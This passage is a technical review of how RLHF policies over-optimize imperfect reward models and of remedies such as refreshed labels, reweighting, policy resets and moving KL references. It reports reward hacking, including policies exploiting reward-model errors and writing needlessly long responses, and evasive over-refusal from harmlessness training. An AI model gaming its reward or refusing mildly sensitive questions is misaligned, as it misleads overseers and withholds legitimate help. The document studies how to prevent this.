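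Support also doesn't measure how many labels there are. The tokens that start a table could be above the threshold whether annotators compared three answers laid out as tables or three thousand, while AdvPO's uncertainty would be about thirty times as large with three. Like AdvPO's score, the check also doesn't account for whether annotators compared tables with other formats, so it would pass tables even if both responses in every pair used one.

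BSPO does not protect against errors that the reward model learned from its labels. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and assume from the start that the reward model is well trained.

### Unsupported but good

BSPO gives every unsupported token the same low value, whether it would have made the response better or worse. The offline reinforcement learning method in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) assigns the minimum value only to unfamiliar actions that it classes as harmful, and raises the value of those it classes as beneficial. This can recover improvements that a support constraint rules out, but it requires telling good unfamiliar actions from bad ones, and the reward model in RLHF is least reliable at making that distinction.

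Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, also regard staying within the support as too conservative. Their method starts with samples from a reference distribution, which for language models is the base or SFT model, and moves them in small steps towards higher reward. The number and size of the steps limit how far the samples can move, but they may still end up outside the reference distribution's support. Xu, Hu and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier ones on offline control and language-model tasks. They advise taking more steps when the value function generalizes well, and taking no steps, which amounts to best-of-n sampling, when its errors on unfamiliar inputs are large. So a developer still has to know how far to trust the reward model, and distance from the SFT model's samples doesn't show this.

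### Prompts without a familiar response

Dai and colleagues also note that a prompt used in reinforcement learning may be so unlike the labelled prompts that every response to it falls outside the support of the labelled data. They leave this limitation to future work.

BSPO wouldn't detect this. $\beta$ is a distribution over next tokens given the prompt, and its probabilities add up to one even when the prompt is about a subject that annotators never saw, so some tokens will nearly always be above the threshold. If all the labelled prompts were about cooking and the new one is about tax law, a fluent answer in ordinary legal language would probably pass, because the underlying language model gives such text high probability, even though the reward model may be unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

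A developer could deal with this by checking prompts separately, for example by measuring how far a prompt's embedding is from those of the labelled prompts, and using BSPO only on prompts that pass. For the rest, the developer would need to collect labels and refit both the reward model and $\beta$.

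## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

AdvPO, RPO and BSPO take the labels as given and keep the policy to responses that those labels help to judge. A developer with access to annotators can instead extend the labels to follow the policy. One round has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model, usually on old and new pairs together.
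4. Rebuild the reference set from the pairs the retrained reward model learned from.
5. Continue training the policy, or restart it from an earlier model.

Most published evidence is about the labels and the policy. The fourth step matters only to developers who measure distance to the labelled data, but mistakes in it can make poorly understood responses look safe.

### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

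Bai and colleagues adopted the loop because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They had split their labelled pairs in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. They suspected that the labelled data contained too few very good responses, so they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its outputs, mixed these with the old pairs, and trained new reward models and policies on the result. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to their existing 96,000.

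A controlled experiment supports the approach. One policy was trained with a reward model that used about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's outputs. The other's reward model used the same number, about a third each from the initial model, from outputs filtered by an early reward model, and from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit wasn't just due to having more labels. The experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the reinforcement-learning policies from that of the filtered outputs, and Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably got better at the task during the project.

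The final reward model was trained on all three kinds of data, but its test accuracy was 74% on pairs from the initial model, 70% on filtered outputs and 67% on outputs of the newer policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. Lower accuracy on new pairs therefore doesn't prove that they fall outside the reward model's training distribution.

Meta also collected labels weekly for its Llama 2 chat models, and accumulated more than 1.4 million comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the latest model's outputs, so Meta gathered new preferences on the latest models before each round of tuning. It trained five successive versions this way, and the last beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge. The versions also differed in how many labels they used and,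 towards the end, in the training algorithm, so comparing them doesn't show how much fresh labels helped.

More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described Meta's models for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions and deployed eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, refreshing the training data from annotators and user conversations each time. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight increased user engagement. Engagement was the stated goal, but it can rise without the answers getting better.

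Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. The depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and its breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit. Regularly refreshed labels didn't prevent this overfitting, so a developer still has to limit how far the policy moves between batches of labels.

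### Accumulating or replacing old pairs

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of running the loop in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million, and the gold model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most settings had eight runs.

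The reward model was trained on all pairs collected so far, on the latest pairs only, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The policy restarted from the SFT model each time. By the fourth round, all three methods avoided the collapse seen in the first round, where the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Training on all pairs worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

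By the fourth round, though, the accumulated dataset was four times as large as the others. With dataset size held constant, mixing old and new pairs was only slightly better than using the latest pairs alone. The advantage of accumulation in this experiment therefore seems to come mostly from having more labels. That is still a good reason to keep old pairs, because the developer has already paid for them and the only drawback is that the reward model takes longer to train.

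Labels on earlier policies' responses are also worth keeping if the policy restarts from the SFT model, because it will again produce similar responses as it trains. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's outputs may score responses accurately late in that training but poorly at the start.

Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' outputs in its Llama 2 preference data. It saw no harm from them and thought they might make reward hacking harder. Meta had a related problem with the responses it trained the policy to imitate, which are separate from the preference pairs. It trained version 3 only on the best samples from version 2, and version 3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

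The earlier bound from Tang and colleagues multiplies the reward model's training error by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, which is why a modest share of new labels can help a lot. They note that labelling outputs closer to the policy's own reduces this factor, but they derive no rule for how many labels to collect.

In the earlier example, 1% of the reference policy's answers are tables and the trained policy writes only tables. If a fraction $c$ of the labelled responses comes from the trained policy and the rest from the reference policy, the factor is

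$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{(1-c) + 100c}}.$$

| Share of labelled responses from the trained policy | Factor on reward-model error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 |

More generally, if the prompts match, the factor is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$ for any old data. With four equal batches, the latest from the current policy, it is at most 2. The developer can keep all the old data and still get most of the protection.

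New labels can reveal the reward model's mistakes, but the model has to learn from them in retraining to correct those mistakes. Suppose it still gives every table a score of 1 when the correct score is 0. With 10% new labels, tables make up 10.9% of the labelled responses, so the root-mean-square error rises from 0.1 to 0.33. Multiplying this by the factor of 3.0 gives a limit of about 1, so the average error on the policy's outputs can still be as high as 1.

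### Reweighting without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit from the old pairs alone. They retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

With enough data, this gives the reward model that best fits human choices on the current policy's outputs, but the amount needed can be large. If tables make up 1% of SFT outputs, only one pair in 10,000 compares two tables. If the current policy writes only tables, those pairs each get a weight of 10,000 and the rest get zero. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would then have about ten usable pairs.

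Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights to keep a few pairs from dominating. In their language-model experiments, they raise the weights to the power 0.001 and also limit the largest ones. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's responses to the reference answers. The third column shows results for a method that samples from the current policy and uses synthetic labels instead of human ones.

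| Task and policy | Standard RL, % | Synthetic labels, % | Reweighting, three stages, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | not tested | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | not tested | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

The improvement is consistent, but reweighting may not explain much of it. A weight of 10,000 raised to the power 0.001 becomes 1.009, so the retrained reward model is trained on almost the same data as the original. In a separate test, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, and in an ablation this change alone produced most of the gain.

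Retraining may instead help because a new reward model makes somewhat different random mistakes, so responses that exploited the old model's mistakes no longer score as well. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would test this, but neither of the two main ablations does so.

Reweighting also requires the SFT model's probability for every labelled response, and the formula is correct only if that model wrote the responses. For a dataset like UltraFeedback, the developer would instead need the probabilities from whichever models wrote them. Reweighting also can't provide information about kinds of responses that annotators never saw.

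### Where to restart the policy

After retraining the reward model, a developer can continue from the latest policy, go back to the SFT model, or start somewhere in between. Wolf and colleagues tested all three. For the intermediate option, they averaged the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the latest version often couldn't recover once they had overoptimized. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted from the SFT model with the same data strategy kept improving. They failed to recover partly because long training makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves it with fewer alternatives to learn from. Averaging produced steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover. It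 did better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters.

Restarting the policy discards useful training along with the effects of overoptimization, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what later rounds can achieve. Continuing might look better if a gold model were used to stop training at the right time. Their experiment instead used a fixed number of steps and almost no KL penalty, so it tests recovery from fairly severe overoptimization.

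Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. The two distributions moved apart at high KL divergence in every round, though more slowly after the first. Each batch of labels widens the range of responses that the reward model scores reliably, but a policy trained for long enough still produces responses outside that range.

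### When retraining reinforces a mistake

Fresh labels may also fail to correct the reward model because the policy influences which mistakes annotators see. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while it updates the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses what a policy would do if its objective included the effect of its outputs on the next reward model.

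The answer is an extra term in the reward. With a fixed encoder, a linear head and squared-error training on true scores, it works out as

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\bar e^{\top} H^{-1} e(x,y),$$

where $U$ is the true score, $e$ is the response's embedding, and $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses. $H$ is the average of $e e^{\top}$ over those responses plus a regularization term, so it resembles AdvPO's $M_D$. Suppose the reward model overrates a response that resembles the policy's usual output. Labelling it will lower the scores of the policy's other responses too, and the extra term takes that future loss into account. Standard training omits the term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse, in which the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them.

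Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds a simplified version of the term. It replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and $\bar e$ with $e$, so the correction is the overestimate times the squared length of the embedding. This takes little compute, but the correction no longer depends directly on how many similar responses the training data contain. Since $U$ is unknown in practice, a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. Roughly, if retraining lowered a response's score, FPO lowers it further.

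In a small simulation with a known true score, standard training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Old data was replaced quickly, since the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples and five were new at each step. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true score, and a larger one helped standard training substantially.

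Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, selecting the best of eight responses each time. Another Llama model of the same size supplied the preference labels. A separate model compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
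| FPO with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Developers can't get the larger gain, because that version queries the source of the labels every time it selects a response. The version without these queries has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which is suggestive for a single pair of policies. Both experiments compare FPO with standard iterative training, so they don't show that collecting new labels is worse than leaving the reward model alone. But they give a reason to be careful about discarding old pairs when the reward model is small.

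### Rebuilding AdvPO's matrix

Once the reward model has learned from new pairs, AdvPO's $M_D$ should include them. In the earlier example with $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, a response at $(0,1)$ had uncertainty $b$. Suppose annotators compare pairs containing eight new responses at $(0,1)$, and for simplicity ignore anything else in those pairs. Each response adds $1^2$ to the second entry:

$$M_{\mathrm{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 + 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U(0,1) = b\sqrt{1/9} = \frac{b}{3}.$$

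This assumes that $b$ is unchanged, but a developer who tunes $b$ as Zhang and colleagues did would probably retune it. Uncertainty at $(1,0)$ stays at $0.1b$. Reducing uncertainty in the second direction to $0.1b$ as well would take 99 labelled responses in total, so the first few labels in a neglected direction reduce uncertainty far more than later ones.

If the encoder stays fixed, the developer can add each new response with embedding $e$ directly to the inverse matrix:

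$$M_{\mathrm{new}}^{-1} = M_D^{-1} - \frac{M_D^{-1}\, e\, e^{\top} M_D^{-1}}{1 + e^{\top} M_D^{-1} e}.$$

This shortcut fails once retraining changes the encoder, because the old matrix describes the old embedding space. Suppose the new encoder swaps the two features. The old labelled responses, previously spread along the first axis, now lie along the second, so their matrix should be $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. A developer who kept $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ would give a response at $(1,0)$ an uncertainty of $0.1b$ instead of $b$. Real encoders change in more complicated ways, but adding new embeddings to an old matrix still mixes two coordinate systems.

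The developer therefore has to save the text of every labelled response and run all of it through the new encoder. For a dataset the size of Llama 2's, that means about 2.8 million responses. This still takes less computation than training the reward model on them, which requires the same computation plus the updates. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) similarly recomputes the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. The developer must also recompute InfoRM's mean and covariance, which belong to one version of the latent space, even if the SFT outputs never change. BSPO needs a new behaviour policy fitted to the updated pairs.

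The matrix should also match the data that trained the head. If the developer discards old pairs, they should also remove those pairs' embeddings from $M_D$. If some pairs have more weight in training, their terms should have proportionally more weight in the sum. Otherwise the uncertainty score relies on evidence that the reward model no longer uses.

Unlabelled policy samples must stay out of $M_D$ for the same reason. $M_D$ is supposed to measure how well human choices determine the head's weights, and a response that nobody judged doesn't help determine them. Adding eight unlabelled responses at $(0,1)$ would also lower the uncertainty there to $b/3$, without making the reward model any more accurate. Adding 10,000 would lower it to about $b/100$. The policy would remove its own penalty by writing the same kind of response often enough, even if that response exploited a mistake in the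 reward model.

Labelling the samples with the reward model itself doesn't help, since those labels only repeat what the model already predicts. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, the synthetic-label method did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of the four settings where they tested it.

Even with genuine labels, $M_D$ can overstate certainty, because it also counts features that both responses in a pair share. If the eight new responses formed four pairs, with both responses in each pair at $(0,1)$, the choices would contain no information about the second weight. Comparing each of the eight with a response whose second feature is zero would provide evidence about that weight.

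Two samples from a heavily trained policy tend to be alike, which is a practical problem when collecting new comparisons. Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots of their policies at once, partly to keep the data varied. For Llama 2, Meta drew the two responses in each comparison from different model variants. Gauthier and colleagues compared each policy response with one from a reference model. This last method suits AdvPO particularly well because it tests the direction in which the policy has drifted from its baseline.

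Nie and colleagues remove some of the pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so their data partly resemble the length-matched pairs discussed earlier with AdvPO. The *RewardUQ* matrix would suit such data better than $M_D$.

### On a schedule or when distances rise

All of these projects collected labels on a schedule, whether weekly, after each deployment or after a fixed amount of training. None waited until a distance to the labelled data crossed a threshold, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would work better.

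One reason to collect labels on a trigger rather than a fixed schedule is that policies drift at different speeds. A weekly schedule may produce redundant labels when little has changed and leave a fast-moving policy unchecked for days. A developer could track the average uncertainty of the policy's responses under $M_D$ and request labels when it rises well above that of held-out labelled responses. But an uncertainty estimate can rise while the reward model is still accurate, as the Gaussian process's estimate did on TL;DR in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Distance also wouldn't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy on familiar-looking responses, which may be more common than a conspicuous failure.

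Updating the reward model too often can make the final policy worse. Ackermann and colleagues found this when they retrained it every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000. They suspect the cause is PPO's critic network, which starts afresh after each update and needs time to become accurate. Human annotators also need time to label new samples, so the trigger for collecting labels has to fire before the policy reaches the region where the reward model fails.

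A small, regular batch of labels together with a distance alarm would cover more cases than either alone. A developer could also hold out part of each batch, as Meta did with 1,000 comparisons per batch for Llama 2, and use it to compare the old reward model with the retrained one. If the retrained model is clearly more accurate on the newest pairs, the old one had fallen behind and the next batch should probably come sooner. Comparing two models on the same pairs avoids the problem in Bai and colleagues' accuracy figures, where newer pairs were also harder.

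### Typical or distant responses

If annotators label random samples from the policy, they see each kind of response about as often as the policy produces it. Random sampling is right for estimating average quality, and Tang and colleagues' coverage factor rewards it. It is less efficient for filling gaps in the labelled data. If 1% of responses use an unfamiliar format, 100 labelled responses will contain about one.

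The matrix lets us compare the two strategies. Suppose the policy writes a response at $(1,0)$ 99% of the time and one at $(0,1)$ 1% of the time. With $M_D = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $b=1$, the average squared uncertainty is $0.99/100 + 0.01/1 = 0.0199$. Labelling one more common response lowers it to 0.0198, while labelling one more rare response lowers it to 0.0149. Labelling the rare kind is better until the second diagonal entry of $M_D$ is about 10, a tenth of the first, because the best allocation of labels is proportional to the square root of each kind's frequency. The eight labels in the earlier update would bring the entry close to that value.

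This calculation favours distant responses, but it assumes that the encoder is reliable and that the policy will keep producing them at the same rate. Some of the most distant responses will be garbled text, which a KL penalty already discourages and annotators needn't spend much time on. A batch chosen for its distance also gives a biased estimate of the policy's quality. The developer should therefore choose part of the batch at random for testing and the rest by distance. None of the experiments above compares the two strategies, so the right proportion is unknown.

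The usefulness of new labels also depends on what annotators are asked to choose. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the harmlessness conversations moved towards worse and worse answers. The resulting policy often gave evasive or exaggerated replies to mildly sensitive questions, with harmlessness scores at the upper end of the range in the labelled data. More labels of the same kind would have added little at that end of the range, because the conversations rarely reached a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best response instead, so that later batches would contain the answers they wanted the policy to learn.

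## Moving the reference policy during training

A developer can also replace the reference policy with the policy trained so far, without collecting new labels to update the reward model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the usual reason: in long training runs, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy barely changes, and copying a recent policy into the reference lets it improve again. The reward model is as reliable as before on any given response, but the policy can now move further from the SFT model.

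### What repeated rounds add up to

Suppose the reward model and $\beta$ stay fixed, each round of training reaches its optimum, and that optimum becomes the next round's reference policy. If $\pi_0$ is the SFT model, the single-round KL optimum derived earlier gives

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}.$$

A single round from the SFT model with coefficient $\beta/K$ has the same optimum as $K$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ in which each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also state this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *BOND* (2024) uses a similar result for best-of-n sampling, where ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

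Take two responses that are equally likely under the SFT model, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$.

| Rounds | Share of the better-scored response | KL from that round's reference | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.012 | 0.603 |

A developer who tracks only the KL divergence from the current reference sees it shrink every round, while the policy's distance from the SFT model grows more than fivefold. With more rounds, the share approaches 100%, whether the reward gap is real or comes from a reward-model error.

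If $\beta$ varies, the sum of $1/\beta$ over the rounds determines the result. Doubling $\beta$ every round therefore keeps the total effect below that of a single round at half the initial $\beta$. If the developer retrains the reward model on new labels between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the successive models' scores, so an error that only one of them makes counts once instead of $K$ times.

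### Trust-region updates for DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference policy while training on a fixed preference dataset. They apply the idea to DPO and two related methods. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO treats losses as weighing more than equal gains. Their trust-region versions, such as TR-DPO, update the reference in one of two ways:

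- A soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference's after every step, with a weight such as 0.6 on the policy.
- A hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps.

The models were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base models trained on UltraFeedback, using either a soft update with weight 0.8 or a hard update every 32 steps. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, then Arena-Hard win rates.

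| Method | Fixed reference, % | Soft updates, % | Hard updates, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 / 15.9 | 27.3 / 21.3 | 27.7 / 20.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 / 17.8 | 29.5 / 19.4 | 28.1 / 21.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 / 12.5 | 14.7 / 14.9 | 16.5 / 14.3 |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large, but the comparison somewhat favours the new methods. The fixed-reference figures come from another group's paper, and the update settings were those that scored best for DPO and IPO in a sweep on AlpacaEval itself. When training started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3, DPO's gain on AlpacaEval shrank to about three points.

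On Anthropic HH, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with soft updates beat plain DPO by 42.4% to 32.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Hard updates every 512 steps won by 41.8% to 34.2% in one table of the paper and by 39.8% to 36.8% in another. Hard updates every 64 steps lost by 29.6% to 51.0%.

### Why a looser constraint might reduce overoptimization

The derivation suggests that moving the reference loosens the constraint, while Gorbatovski and colleagues report less overoptimization with a moving reference. These findings are compatible because the researchers compare quality at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. At small divergences, the fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At larger ones, quality fell with a fixed reference but held up better with a moving one. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their best policies end up further from the SFT model. The derivation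 describes where training would end if every round reached its optimum, while these policies made a single pass through the data.

To explain the difference in quality, Gorbatovski and colleagues look at the curvature of DPO's loss. Let $s$ be the implied reward of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. The second derivative of the loss is

$$\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2 s + \sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla s\,(\nabla s)^{\top}\big].$$

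At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $s=0$ and $\sigma(s)=0.5$. As the policy learns to separate the two responses, $s$ becomes negative and both terms shrink. At $s=-4$, the factor $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ falls from 0.25 to 0.018. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a flat loss makes this shift hard to reverse, and that copying the policy into the reference restores the curvature by returning $s$ to zero.

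Some of their evidence fits this explanation. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one labelled pair, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO moved it to the preferred sequence. On Anthropic HH, TR-DPO gave higher probability than DPO to both preferred and rejected responses when the two policies were the same distance from the SFT model.

Other evidence counts against curvature as the main cause. In their plots for Anthropic HH, the batch average of $\sigma(s)$ stays above 0.43. If most pairs were near that average, $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ would have fallen by only about 2%, though an average can hide pairs where the loss has gone flat. They note that a smaller $\beta$ keeps $\sigma(s)$ closer to 0.5, which should protect DPO. Yet their example of an overoptimized DPO policy used a $\beta$ of only 0.01. KTO didn't overoptimize in the toy problem, but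 moving its reference helped on real data.

The timing of the updates raises further doubts. With a soft weight of 0.6, the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average, while a hard update every 64 steps leaves it about 32 steps behind. Yet the soft version beat DPO and the hard version lost to it, so the reference's age can't fully explain the results. On the summarization data, the published settings imply about 573 training steps, so a hard update every 512 steps would happen only once, when the learning rate had fallen to about 13% of its peak. It's hard to see how that single update could produce the reported margins, some of which are too large to be chance, such as 50.8% to 34.2% for KTO with 12 billion parameters.

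### Resets with an explicit reward model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR with a gold reward model. They sampled the labelled pairs from the SFT model, trained a proxy on the gold model's labels, and compared DPO with Dr.GRPO, the GRPO variant described earlier. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's summary above the reference summary.

| Policy | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
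|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

TR-DPO made no clear difference here, which is another reason to doubt that moving the reference reliably helps DPO. But resets helped GRPO a lot in three of the four models.

Resets also allow a much stronger penalty within each round. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched penalty coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without. Five complete rounds at 0.3 would have the same optimum as one complete round at 0.06, so the two ranges aren't as different as they look.

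Ackermann and colleagues tested whether lowering $\beta$ gives the same benefit as resetting the reference policy. They kept the SFT model as the reference and used $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This schedule beat a constant $\beta$ but didn't match resets, so the benefit depends on the route that training takes as well as the optimum.

They think long rounds lead the policy to flat regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its score. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, sharp peaks are more likely to be reward-model errors. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses, labelled by the gold model, fell late in each round, after the reward had levelled off. This is more direct evidence than a higher win rate, because it measures the reward model on the responses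 the policy now produces. The benefit was not clear on AlpacaFarm. Resets and an ordinary KL penalty were within half a point of each other for the two smaller models, and resets did worse for the largest, at 49.2% to 52.8%.

Resets can also help for a purely computational reason. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the initial model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Simple policy-gradient training raises the average reward but makes that response exponentially rare, so training then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the best response from becoming rare early in training. Strong penalties with repeated resets avoid the problem. However,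 the theory assumes the reward is correct. With a flawed reward model, the resets would also help the policy reach responses that the reward model overrates.

### Weighing the initial policy against the current one

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep part of the penalty on the SFT model. At step $t$ they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big),$$

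where $A$ is the response's reward minus the current policy's average for that prompt, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Since the two weights add up to one, the penalties combine into a single KL penalty towards a policy proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

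This limits how far repeated rounds can move the policy. If the reward stays fixed and $\pi_t \propto \pi_0 e^{c_t r}$, the update gives $c_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)c_t + 1/\beta$. This converges to $1/(\alpha\beta)$, so the policy converges to the optimum of a single round with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. In the two-response example with $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of the better-scored response rises to 73%, 82%, 85% and 87% over four rounds and converges to about 88%. With $\alpha=0$, there is no such limit and the $K$-round result applies again.

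Their algorithm, DAR, turns the update into weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples four responses to each prompt from the current policy and trains on each with weight

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A/\beta},\ 20\right\}.$$

DAR also divides the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch, so a given reward gap has more effect when the scores are close together, and the limit above holds only approximately. In the main experiments, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, so a response one standard deviation above average has a reward factor of $e^{20}$. Its weight stays at the cap of 20 unless the response has become more than $e^{170}$ times as likely as under the SFT model. The pull towards the SFT model therefore mostly affects responses with near-average scores.

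He and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 models and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their responses with the SFT model's.

| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% | 78.80% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% | 85.15% |
| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% | 92.42% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarization, and the two were almost equal on harmlessness. In a separate run with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR scored 8.54 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.43 for GRPO and 8.33 for the initial model.

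Changing PPO to use both penalties raised its helpfulness win rate from 80.9% to 88.4%, so DAR's supervised loss isn't the only source of improvement. In an ablation, lowering $\alpha$ improved results and lengthened responses, but at $\alpha=0$, where the reference moves completely, the policy hacked the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which never ended.

The main experiments don't show how far the policy can safely move from labelled data, because they used no preference dataset; a 72-billion-parameter language model scored the responses directly. He and colleagues plot DAR's reward against KL divergence from the combined reference, but plot the other methods' reward against divergence from the SFT model. A policy can be close to the combined reference and far from the SFT model, as in the table of rounds above, so these plots don't show that DAR gets more reward at the same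 distance from the SFT model.

### Re-estimating the mean and covariance

Distance scores carry a similar risk. InfoRM's penalty uses the mean and covariance of SFT outputs, and a developer who has moved the reference policy might want to update these too. But if the new estimates come from the current policy's samples, a response that exploits the reward model looks more normal the more often the policy writes it.

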